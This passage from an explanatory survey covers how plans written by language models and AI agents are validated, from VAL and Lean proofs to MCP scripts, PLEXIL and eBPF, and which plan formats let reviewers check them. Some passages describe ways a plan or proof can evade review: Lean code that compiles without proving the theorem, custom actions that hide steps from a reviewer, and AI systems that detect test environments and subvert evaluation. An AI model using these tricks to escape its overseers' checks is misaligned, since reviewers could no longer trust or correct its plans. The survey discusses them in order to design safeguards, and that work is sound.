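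Researchers are also still studying regression and progression, the logical operations behind these methods. Regression works backwards from a question, whereas progression updates the description of the world after each action. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) examines how large the updated descriptions become and when progression is decidable. A validator that works forwards would have to store such a description for every situation it needs to distinguish.

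## Language models that write plans as code, 2022 to 2026

Golog lets a programmer write the outline of a plan and leave the details to an interpreter. Since 2022, researchers have also had large language models such as GPT-4, which generate text and computer code, write plans. These plans come in four main formats:

- a list of actions;
- a PDDL description of the task, which a conventional planner then solves;
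- a program that produces an action list for any task in a family;
- a program that controls a robot or calls software tools directly as it runs.

### Lists and task descriptions

VAL can check a language model's action list just as it checks any other, but getting a correct list is harder. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models do poorly when asked for a list directly. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, do much better, but they still tend to do worse than conventional planners on large tasks. Asking for lists also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to run again for every task and generate every action as text.

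When the model writes a PDDL description, it only translates the request from ordinary language, and a conventional planner finds the plan. The resulting list of actions is valid for the description, but the description may be wrong. If a user asks a robot to fetch a parcel and then lock the door, and the model omits the door from the goal, VAL will accept a plan that leaves the door unlocked. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems often need an expert to correct the PDDL.

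### Robot programs that read sensors

In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang, Huang and colleagues had a language model write Python programs that control robots. One request was to move a coke can a bit to the right. Earlier systems would return three steps: pick up the can, move a bit right, put it down. This plan works only if the robot already has a skill for "move a bit right". The generated program instead closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and releases the can at the new position.

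The programs can also contain loops that depend on sensors. When asked to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it is to the left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a loop that compares the two positions before each move. If the block starts 22 cm to the left of the bowl, the loop runs five times. Nobody can write out the list of actions without knowing that distance. If the gripper keeps failing to pick up the block, the loop never ends. As with the loop that fells a tree, validating this plan requires a model of what each action does, in this case how it changes the distance.

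Liang and colleagues checked programs without such a model. Before running a program, they only made sure that it contained no import statements, no special variables whose names begin with two underscores, and no calls to "exec" or "eval", two Python functions that run text as code. A program can call a function that has the language model write more code, for instance to work out which block is leftmost. A person reading the first program sees this call but not the code that the model will write.

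The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes two later systems. Code-BT turns generated programs into behaviour trees, a standard structure for robot control that selects actions by testing conditions. The other system uses language models to predict what robot code will do, so that developers need fewer tests on real robots. Neither method proves that a program works. A behaviour tree that tests the current state is a reactive plan, so validating it may still require following the whole run, and a language model's prediction can be wrong.

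Even a correct proof about robot code would depend on assumptions about the hardware. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), another survey, calls this the central bottleneck because code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous, partly random, and affected by calibration and contact with objects.

### Programs that solve a family of tasks

Silver, Dan and colleagues had GPT-4 write generalized plans (*Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, 2023). They gave it a PDDL domain and two example tasks, then asked for a summary, a strategy that needs no search, and a Python function, in that order. The function takes a task's objects, start state and goal, and returns a list of actions. An automatic procedure ran the function on at most ten training tasks. It sent GPT-4 an error message if the function crashed, ran for more than 30 seconds, returned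 badly formed actions or produced a list that VAL rejected. GPT-4 could correct its program up to four times.

In one example, a robot has to deliver newspapers, and VAL reports that the robot can't pick up a paper at step 3 because it isn't at the right location. The message concerns one list of actions, but GPT-4 has to use it to repair the program that produced the list. In the newspaper domain, the programs solved 90% of the test tasks with these corrections and 10% without them.

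Stein and colleagues added a step before the code, in which the model writes its strategy as pseudocode, a structured outline of a program, and then follows the outline itself on small tasks. VAL checks the resulting lists of actions. In a parcel-transport domain, one outline left out unloading a package from the truck at the airport. VAL reported that the package couldn't be loaded onto the aeroplane, and the model added the missing step. This check is indirect, because the model can make a mistake while following a correct outline.

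The next table shows the average share of test tasks solved in the seven domains that Silver and colleagues used. The results in the last two columns come from the same tasks and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the difference between them is due to the method. The results in the first column come from different tasks.

| Domain | Silver's method, GPT-4 | Silver's method, DeepSeek | Stein's method, DeepSeek |
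|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Ferry | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Forest (later Hiking) | 100% | 33% | 86% |
| Gripper | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Heavy | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| Miconic | 1% | 41% | 83% |
| Spanner | 10% | 33% | 100% |

Across 17 domains, Stein and colleagues' method solved 82% of tasks and Silver's solved 56%. A conventional planner solved 95% with the same limit of 45 seconds per task. The programs were faster than the planner on 97% of the tasks that both could solve, and their plans were 1.1 times as long on average.

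These averages can hide large differences between programs. In the Spanner domain, a man walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end, and each spanner works only once. With GPT-4o and one setting of the new method, the programs from three runs solved an average of 33% of the test tasks. The best program solved all of them, so the other two solved practically none.

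In both studies, a program was correct on a task if it returned a valid list within the time limit. Stein and colleagues also shuffled the objects and facts in the input four times and required a valid list each time, since a program's output can depend on their order. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a program works on every task, so they also analysed by hand the programs that had solved all test tasks. These programs came from 12 domains for GPT-4o and 14 for DeepSeek. They concluded that these programs solve every task that the standard task generators can produce. In the Ferry tasks from these generators, no car is on the ferry at the start and the goal doesn't say where the ferry should end up, so the conclusion doesn't cover tasks that require the ferry to return to its home island.

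Someone with only one task to solve does not need to know whether the program always works. They can run it to get an action list, then check the list with VAL before the agent does anything. The language model does not have to write the list, but the validator still has to read all of it, which is impractical for a plan as long as the 64-disc Towers of Hanoi solution.

Murray and colleagues look for programs that produce short plans. Their system stores a population of Python programs and repeatedly has GPT-4o combine and vary some of them. After a validator has checked each plan, the system scores each program by its average plan length on the training tasks, plus a large penalty for each task it fails to solve. The more programs the system has stored, the more strongly it favours those with short plans. With two programs stored, one whose plans are ten actions shorter on average is 1.4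 times as likely as the other to be picked first. With twenty, the same difference makes it 2.7 times as likely.

In eight domains, these programs scored 0.91 on a competition measure that rewards short plans, against 0.93 for the best conventional planners. Generating a program cost an average of $1.82 per domain. Murray and colleagues define a generalized plan as a solution to a finite set of tasks. Under that definition, running a program on every task in the set proves it correct, but only for those tasks.

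### Policies restricted to applicable actions

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) had language models write policies, which are reactive plans in the form of Python programs. At each step, the program receives the current state and a list of applicable actions, and chooses one. If it returns anything else, the surrounding software picks an applicable action at random. The software simulates the run and returns the sequence of actions taken only if the run reaches the goal.

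Every list that this system returns is therefore valid, which is what Chen and colleagues mean by calling the policies sound. The lists need no separate validator because the simulation already validates them. This guarantee would also hold for a policy that always chose at random. It doesn't ensure that a run reaches the goal, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may never stop.

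The policies solved 563 of 900 tasks from ten domains, with 30 minutes allowed for each task. LAMA, a leading conventional planner, solved 557. The policies solved all 90 tasks in each of six domains, but only 23 of the 360 tasks in the other four. A combined system that could also use search solved 630. Some of the policies' plans were poor, with costs up to 100 times LAMA's in a transport domain. This was partly because the policies sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones.

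The simulation has to finish before the agent acts. If the agent carried out each action as soon as the policy chose it, every action would still be applicable, but the agent could get stuck. In the Spanner domain, the man can walk on even when he has too few spanners, and he can't go back for more.

### Programs with machine-checked proofs

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a proof along with each program. They used Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks every step of a proof.

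Their system works as follows:

1. A converter translates the PDDL domain into Lean, including the precondition and effect of every action.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol writes a function called "solve", which takes a start state and a goal and returns an action list. The system tests it on six small tasks and checks the lists with VAL.
3. The model writes a proof that "solve" works for every task that meets certain constraints.
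4. If Lean rejects the proof, the model receives the error message and tries again.

The theorem has the form

for all s and g: if s and g meet the constraints, then every action in solve(s, g) is applicable in turn, and the final state satisfies g.

In Spanner, for example, the constraints require at least as many spanners as nuts, a corridor without cycles, loose nuts at the start and a goal of tightening all of them. A program that picked up only one spanner at each location would pass any test in which no location has more than one. But it could not be proved correct, because the constraints also allow a problem with three nuts and all three spanners at one location, where the program would pick up only one.

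The model produced proofs for 12 of 13 domains. For seven, it wrote the whole proof at once and then corrected it. For the other six, it returned a message that the proof was too complex, so Stein and colleagues had it sketch the proof as a series of smaller statements and prove them one by one. This worked for every one except Transport. The Transport program solved all the easy and medium competition tasks they tried, so it may well be correct, but nobody has a machine-checked proof of that. Earlier automatic proofs covered only simple cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle.

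The proofs are much longer than the programs. The table counts the definitions and statements that the model wrote and excludes those the system supplied.

| Domain | In the program | In the proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 5 | 9 | 9 minutes |
| Logistics | 16 | 46 | 20 minutes |
| Spanner | 9 | 46 | 49 minutes |
| Goldminer | 16 | 71 | 47 minutes |
| Rovers | 17 | 66 | 54 minutes |

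No algorithm can find a proof for every correct program, but once a proof exists, the kernel can check it mechanically. Adding a proof makes the text longer and validation easier, while compressing a list into a program does the opposite. The proof also covers infinitely many tasks, whereas VAL checks one list at a time.

Language models sometimes produce Lean code that compiles without proving the intended result. The code may redefine notation so that the statement means something else, add an unjustified axiom, or use features of Lean that bypass the kernel. Stein and colleagues therefore reject code that changes how Lean reads later text, require the exact theorem to appear in the final file, and allow only Lean's standard axioms. They also rebuild the file from scratch and run a separate checker on it.

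Most of what remains unproved is in the input. Stein and colleagues wrote the constraints by hand, and the theorem doesn't apply to tasks that violate them, such as one in which some nuts are already tight. If the constraints contradicted one another, every program would satisfy the theorem, because there would be no tasks to solve. Checking that a few real tasks meet the constraints rules this out. Stein and colleagues left out two domains because it was hard to specify which tasks in them are solvable. They also argue on paper that translating from PDDL preserves the meaning, but the kernel doesn't check the Python converter that does the translation.

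### Scripts that call software tools

AI agents that work with office software have begun to write scripts too. These agents are language models that can call tools, for example to read a document or update a customer record. Many reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard launched in November 2024. The model usually makes one tool call at a time and reads the result before choosing the next.

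Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published on 4 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), recommends having the model write a program that makes the tool calls. Its two main reasons concern tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and users pay for. First, the descriptions of hundreds of tools can fill the model's input before it reads the request. Second, when the model makes the calls itself, every result passes through it. To copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting into a sales database, the model has to read it and write it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens. A program can copy the text directly, and can run loops and conditions without waiting for the model.

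In Anthropic's example, loading only the necessary tool descriptions reduces the input from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Measured savings are smaller. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that scripts reduced average use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. AIMultiple, an industry analysis site, measured a total reduction of 77%, although the model wrote 2.2 times as much text because it had to write code. The saving depends on how much of the original input was tool descriptions and intermediate results.

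One example from Anthropic asks which members of a team spent more than their travel budget. The script gets the list of members, looks up the budget for each job level and fetches each person's expenses. It then adds them up and prints the name, total and limit for each person who spent too much. With 20 people on three levels, it makes 24 tool calls. What a reviewer can see depends on whether the agent uses separate calls or a script:

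| Time | Separate calls | One script |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | a request for the team list | the whole script, but no names, levels or amounts |
| During the run | each call with its actual inputs, chosen by the model after reading earlier results | each call with its actual inputs, computed by the script from earlier results |
| At the end | all results, which the model has also read | all results, but the model has read only the printed names, totals and limits |

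A reviewer of the script can see from the start which tools it can call, instead of learning of each call only when the model requests it. But the reviewer can't see inputs that depend on earlier results. That matters little here, since all three tools only read data. If the script also sent a warning to everyone over the limit, the reviewer would have to approve the messages without knowing who would get them. The developer's software still receives each tool request as the script runs, so it could stop a message before it is sent.

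The travel script may also contain a mistake. It compares the total of all the expenses the tool returns with the travel limit, which is correct only if those expenses are all travel costs, and the tool's description mentions expenses in general. If a laptop pushed the total over the limit, the script would report an employee who had stayed within the travel budget, and the model would receive only the name, the total and the limit. With separate calls, the model would have had the laptop in its input and might have detected the problem, but it would also have had to add up more than 2,000 items itself.

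VAL can't check either version, because the tools have no formal preconditions and effects and the user's question isn't a formal goal. Anthropic says the standard format for tool descriptions specifies which inputs are well formed, but not how to use a tool properly. Anthropic's accuracy figures measure whether the final answers were right, not whether the scripts would work on other data. It also warns that running generated code requires an isolated environment, resource limits and monitoring.

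Agents can also save working scripts as functions and reuse them in later tasks, so a mistake in one script can affect many runs. In *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a blog commentary on Anthropic's proposal, mbgsec asks why agents should immediately run the tools they write when someone could review each new tool first.

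## Which plan format to require of an AI planner

Several proposals for safe AI depend on people or programs examining a plan before an agent carries it out. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* has some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps. In a follow-up, *Role Architectures*, people choose the plan, while AI systems help to evaluate and explain the options. Drexler's only requirements for the format are that plan descriptions be external to the AI system and interpretable. The systems that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, and people may be able to as well. He considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. One reader comments that some plans would involve terabytes of machine instructions, so other AI systems would have to check them.

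In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework in which a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. Their definition sets conditions for the model, the specification and the guarantee, but not for the form of a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) also concentrates on the world model rather than the plan, and proposes that agents should learn this model in a form that people can analyse formally.

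ARIA, a British research funding agency, runs a programme with similar aims. The programme's original goal, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA's *Funded projects* describes work on formal languages for the models and safety specifications that such checks need. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has since moved towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

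A planner could satisfy Drexler's condition with a list, a set of macros or a program. The computation needed to check these formats varies from trivial to unlimited, so anyone who wants reviewable plans also has to choose a format.

### Requirements that conflict

Zanuttini and colleagues list five requirements for a policy:

- People can understand it, so that someone can justify the agent's decisions after a failure.
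- It is concise, because storage may be limited, for instance in a tiny robot travelling through a human body.
- It is generic, which means that people can use it for many tasks of the same kind.
- It is verifiable by a reasonably efficient algorithm.
- It is quick to execute.

They add that planning researchers already know these requirements to be incompatible. Their Minesweeper example shows the conflict. The player has to clear a board without clicking on a hidden mine, using hints about how many neighbouring squares contain mines. Their knowledge-based program repeatedly clicks on every square the agent knows to be safe, until the agent knows it has reached the objective. The program is easy to read, needs only about one line per square, and can be used with any hints. But to choose a click, the agent has to reason about every arrangement of mines that fits the hints. If the hints never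 reveal another safe square, the program runs forever, so a validator has to work out what the agent will be able to deduce.

Zanuttini and colleagues mean to sacrifice only quick execution, but their own complexity results cast doubt on verifiability too.

The requirements may conflict little on a single task. The macro plan for the 64-disc Towers of Hanoi meets every requirement except that of being generic.

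For someone who reviews an AI system's plans, verifiability matters most. Genericity is often the easiest requirement to drop, because the planner can write a new plan for each task. Conciseness matters on a tiny robot but much less on a server, which can store a list of a million actions.

### Five candidate rules

Suppose an AI planner has to move 2,000 mailboxes from an old server to a new one. It can copy a mailbox to the new server, and it can delete the original only once the new server has a copy. The model has one variable for each pairing of a mailbox with a server, 4,000 in total. A reviewer could impose any of the following rules on the plan.

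| Rule | What a validator can check | What the planner can no longer write |
|---|---|---|
| a list of limited length | whether the plan works, and any rule that is easy to test on a single state | longer plans; reactions to observations |
| non-circular macros over actions without conditional effects | whether the plan works, its length, its use of resources, and rules about a few variables | branches; many long plans without enough exact repetition |
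| a program with bounded loops | that the program ends | loops that continue for as long as necessary |
| a program from a decidable fragment | whether the program works, often for infinitely many tasks | loops, actions or choices outside the fragment |
| any program, with a check of its expanded run only | whether that run works | reactions to observations during execution |

### Lists and macros

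A list for the mailboxes has 4,000 actions. Validating it takes at most about 32 million elementary steps, which a computer can do in seconds. In the same pass, the validator can check a rule that involves every mailbox, such as "at most 50 mailboxes are on both servers at once", because it computes the complete state after each action.

A limit of a million actions would still exclude some solvable tasks, such as the twenty-bit counter, whose only plan has 1,048,575 actions.

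People can also have trouble understanding a long list. Someone reading four thousand lines can easily miss that the plan is to copy each mailbox and then delete the original, just as someone reading a list of moves can miss the recursive solution to the Towers of Hanoi. The planner can solve this by providing a short program along with the list. People read the program, while the validator checks the list and the agent executes it. Software can run the program and confirm that it produces exactly the same list, so the plan people approve is the one the agent executes.

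Macros hardly shorten this plan, because they abbreviate only exact repetitions and every mailbox has a different name. Parameters would help, because one definition, move(m), could stand for copying and deleting any mailbox m. As with automaton plans, validation stays easy if the rule also limits the number of different calls, and this plan has only 2,000. Macros without parameters suit jobs such as running a machine through the same cycle a million times.

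The ban on conditional effects is a more serious restriction. The effect of moving a briefcase, for example, depends on what is in it. Without conditional effects, the model needs a separate version of the action for every possible set of contents, or 1,024 versions for ten items. But if the start state is known and all effects are predictable, the planner can work out the contents at each step and name the right version, so the model has to include only the versions that the plan uses. The planner does more work, and one macro can no longer cover two trips with different contents. The restriction is still worth having because, by the doubling argument, validating macro plans with conditional effects is PSPACE-complete.

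The reviewer should also limit a macro plan's expanded length, which is easy to compute.

### Loop bounds and step limits

Rules for safety-critical software already restrict loops. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) proposed ten rules for C programs. Developers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were then trying them out on mission-critical software. One rule bans recursion, direct or indirect. Another requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a checking tool can easily prove. If a program goes through a list of unknown length, the programmer must add a maximum, and the program must report an error if it exceeds that maximum. Loops that are meant to run forever, as in a process scheduler, are exempt, but the tool should be able to prove that they can't end.

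These rules help tools prove that a program ends and stays within its memory, but they don't prove that it achieves its purpose. Holzmann therefore also asks for an average of at least two assertions per function, to test for conditions that should never arise in practice. He admits that his rules may seem draconian, but says that developers often find them beneficial once they get used to them.

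A loop bound rules out "while the tree is standing, chop". For most practical jobs this matters little, because the planner can instead write "chop at most 100 times, and report failure if the tree is still standing".

The bigger problem is that bounding each loop only weakly limits the length of the whole run. Six nested loops of at most 1,000 passes each can make 10¹⁸ passes, which would take about 31,700 years at a million passes per second. A single loop with a 19-digit bound can run as long, and each further digit makes the run ten times longer. Such programs satisfy Holzmann's rule on loops, since a tool can easily check the bounds. If they can test the state or use actions with conditional effects, validating them is PSPACE-hard, again by the doubling argument.

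A limit on the total number of steps avoids this problem. The validator runs the program on the model, counts the steps, and rejects the plan if the count exceeds the limit. If the limit is a million steps, simulation is quick however the planner writes the loops. The validator doesn't need a bound for each loop or a proof that the program ends.

The count has to include the program's own calculations, because otherwise the program could compute for years between two actions. The reviewer has to set the limit, because the planner might choose another 19-digit number. If a correct plan exceeds the limit, the validator can still check it in stages by starting each stage from the state in which the previous one ended.

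### Decidable fragments and free programs

A step limit is enough for one known start state, but not for a plan that has to work for any number of mailboxes. The reviewer could then require a program from a class whose validation is decidable, such as plans with simple loops, or Golog programs with restricted actions and tests. For example, each pass of the loop "While any mailbox is on the old server, copy one and delete the original" leaves one fewer mailbox there, so a validator can prove that the plan works for every number of mailboxes without simulating it.

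Validation that is decidable can still be impractical. Some of the known upper bounds for Golog programs are doubly exponential. A reviewer can set a time limit and reject every plan that the validator hasn't approved by then. This is safe because the validator never accepts a faulty plan, but the reviewer will reject some correct ones. It also helps if the planner can tell from a program's text whether it belongs to the permitted class. The planner can do this for a rule about the shape of loops, but not in general for a rule about how many facts can hold at once. Alternatively, the planner could write any program and supply a machine-checked proof with it.

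For a single task, it is simpler to let the planner submit any program and check only its output with VAL. The reviewer runs the program in an isolated environment with a step limit and records the resulting list of actions.

The program might behave differently when it runs again, because it could use random numbers, read the clock or detect that it is running in a simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI systems that recognise a test environment and subvert the evaluation. The agent should therefore execute the recorded list and never run the program again, so that any difference in the program's behaviour has no effect on the world.

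This also means the agent can't adapt. If copying mailbox 812 fails, the rest of the list may no longer be valid, and the agent has to stop and get a new plan.

### Plans that react to observations

Suppose the agent compares each copy with the original and copies the mailbox again if they differ. Each comparison can have two results, so the first round of comparisons has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes. If the agent can retry without limit, the number of possible runs is infinite. The program has a different expansion for each sequence of observations. A validator can simulate the run in which every copy is perfect, but that run won't reveal a mistake in the instructions for damaged copies.

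NASA developed PLEXIL, the Plan Execution Interchange Language, for plans that react in this way. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes with conditions for starting, ending and repeating. *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* (Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu) gives the example of a rover that drives one metre at a time until a wheel gets stuck and takes up to ten pictures on the way. The list of actions depends on when the wheel gets stuck, which nobody knows in advance.

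Dowek and colleagues prove that a plan always behaves the same way if it receives the same sequence of readings from the outside world. Engineers can therefore record the readings during a mission and reproduce the run in a simulator afterwards. To predict the run, they would need all the readings beforehand, which is rarely possible in space.

PLEXIL can also express any computation, including ones that never end. In one example, x starts at 0 and a node adds 1 to it for as long as it is not negative, so the plan never finishes responding to the first event. Dowek and colleagues describe a variant that limits how many times a node can repeat before the system checks the outside world again. Every response then ends, but sometimes before the plan has finished reacting.

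PLEXIL's main protection works during execution. Nodes can have preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and the system aborts a node if one of them fails. If a rule forbids deleting a mailbox without a correct copy, a precondition can enforce it whatever the rest of the plan does. But such a check can't establish in advance that the plan will reach its goal, and the agent may have to stop in an awkward state. For checks before execution, PLEXIL includes a static plan checker and two simulators, according to its user guide, last updated in 2024. *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language* (Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues, 2012) adds a tool for model checking plans.

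NASA has used PLEXIL on rovers, an automated drill and drones, and in demonstrations for the International Space Station. An experiment planned for the lunar spacecraft LADEE never flew. PLEXIL isn't a precedent for safety-critical use, because NASA's *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) Software User's Manual* (2018) classifies the software as research-level and warns that its development did not follow the standards for safety-critical systems.

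Linux has a stricter system, eBPF, which checks programs for all possible inputs before they run. It lets programmers load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash the computer or leak data. As eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains, the kernel's verifier first goes through the program's branches. If a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier examines one case with values from 10 to 20 and another with values from 21 to 30.

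The verifier counts every instruction it examines on every path and rejects the program if the total exceeds a million. Before Linux 5.2, this limit was 128,000, and no program could have more than about 4,000 instructions. Unprivileged users are still limited to 4,096, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023). A program with no branches could have a million instructions, but twenty branches in a row can produce 1,048,576 paths, which is too many unless the verifier can discard some of them.

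Since Linux 5.3, the verifier has also accepted loops if it can show that they end, although the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page still describes a check that disallows them. The verifier examines loops one iteration at a time, so a 20-instruction loop with a few branches and up to 100 iterations uses a few thousand instructions of the budget. A bound of 10¹⁸ doesn't help the programmer, because the budget limits the verifier's total work.

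Most eBPF programs are too small to reach the limit, but large projects such as Cilium, which provides networking for cloud software, regularly have to adjust their code to pass the verifier. Developers often get around the limit by splitting a program into several that jump to one another, because the verifier checks each of them separately. Splitting a plan this way would be risky if the validator checked each part without taking into account the state in which the previous part ends.

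The eBPF verifier checks only a narrow kind of safety. According to eBPF Docs, programs must finish within a reasonable time, must not read memory they aren't allowed to, and must not deadlock. A program meant to block one sender on a network could meet all these conditions and still block everyone. Plan validation must also check that the goal holds at the end of every run, which requires a model of the actions as well as the program.

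The mailbox plan would quickly exceed such a budget if the validator followed all combinations of results. But copying one mailbox doesn't affect any other, so the validator can check the instructions for a single mailbox under every result and apply its conclusion to all 2,000. Similarly, the eBPF verifier can check a function once, without assuming anything about its inputs, and then rely on that check wherever the program calls the function. Checking one part at a time works less well for plans whose parts share fuel, time or storage space.

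Another solution is to use short lists with observations between them. The agent copies 100 mailboxes and reports the comparison results, and then the planner writes the next list. Drexler's system would similarly revise its plans as results came in. Twenty rounds would be enough for the mailboxes if no copy failed, and each list would be easy to check. However, a series of valid lists can still lead to a dead end, as when the man in the Spanner domain walks past the spanners he needs. To prevent this, the reviewer can require each plan to include a second list that leads from the plan's final state back to a safe one. For the mailboxes, the planner could keep all the originals until the comparisons have succeeded.

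Reviewing every round takes time, and a commenter on Drexler's post doubts that an organisation with people at each decision could respond quickly enough to a hostile AI. If an agent has to act within milliseconds, people can't approve each list, so the reviewer has to check all branches in advance or rely on conditions that a program tests during execution.

### Actions that contain programs

Even a rule that allows only short lists can fail if the planner may define its own actions. *On planning with programs that sense* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) shows how to turn a Golog program into a single action. The method works backwards through the program to find when it can run and what each fact will be afterwards. These results become the action's precondition and conditional effects. Any loops in the program must have a fixed maximum number of passes, so that the method can unroll them.

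In Baier and McIlraith's experiment, an agent has to find objects in four rooms and bring them back. The program "seek" sends the agent to the first room to look for a given object. If the object is there, the agent picks it up and returns. Otherwise it tries the next room. With "seek" as a single action, the planner Contingent FF solved the task for five objects in 0.03, presumably seconds. Without it, the planner needed 5.01 for three objects and ran out of memory for four. Baier and McIlraith don't claim that the experiment is rigorous, but "seek" clearly helps because it removes the branching from the plan. Five objects can be distributed over four rooms in 1,024 ways, and a plan in basic actions has to branch according to what the agent finds. With "seek", the plan is a list of five actions.

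This list satisfies a rule against branches only because the branches are now in the model. Baier and McIlraith's method describes an action by considering every sequence that its program can produce. That is manageable for "seek", but a program with twenty independent if-statements in a row can produce 1,048,576 sequences. The validator then has to either read a huge model or work through the program each time it evaluates the action. In both cases, the check looks easy if its difficulty is measured only against the size of the plan.

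The new action can also hide information a reviewer needs. In another of their examples, an agent spray-paints an object, looks at the result, and uses a brush if the paint is poor. When these steps are combined into a single action, its effect is that the object is well painted. A reviewer who wants to forbid the brush near a particular object can't tell from that effect whether the agent will use it. The mailbox task allows a more extreme case, in which the planner adds an action "move everything" whose effect is the goal. A plan containing only that action is valid in the model, but it doesn't show whether the agent makes the copies before it deletes the originals.

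A rule about format therefore also has to specify the permitted actions, and someone other than the planner should write their preconditions and effects. If the planner defines new actions, it should also supply their programs. Baier and McIlraith prove that replacing each new action with its program gives a plan that still works. The reviewer can apply the rule to this expanded plan, where all the branches are visible again.

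Expansion isn't possible if the program belongs to someone else. Baier and McIlraith developed their method for web services, such as an airline's booking site, which an agent can treat as single actions. AI agents use software tools in the same way, and the reviewer of a list of tool calls has to trust the description of each tool. A tool that runs any code it receives defeats the rule, because a list with one call to it can contain any program. The reviewer has to exclude such tools or treat the code as part of the plan. eBPF has a restriction of this kind, which lets each type of program call only certain kernel functions, and the verifier checks that the program passes them the right kinds of input.
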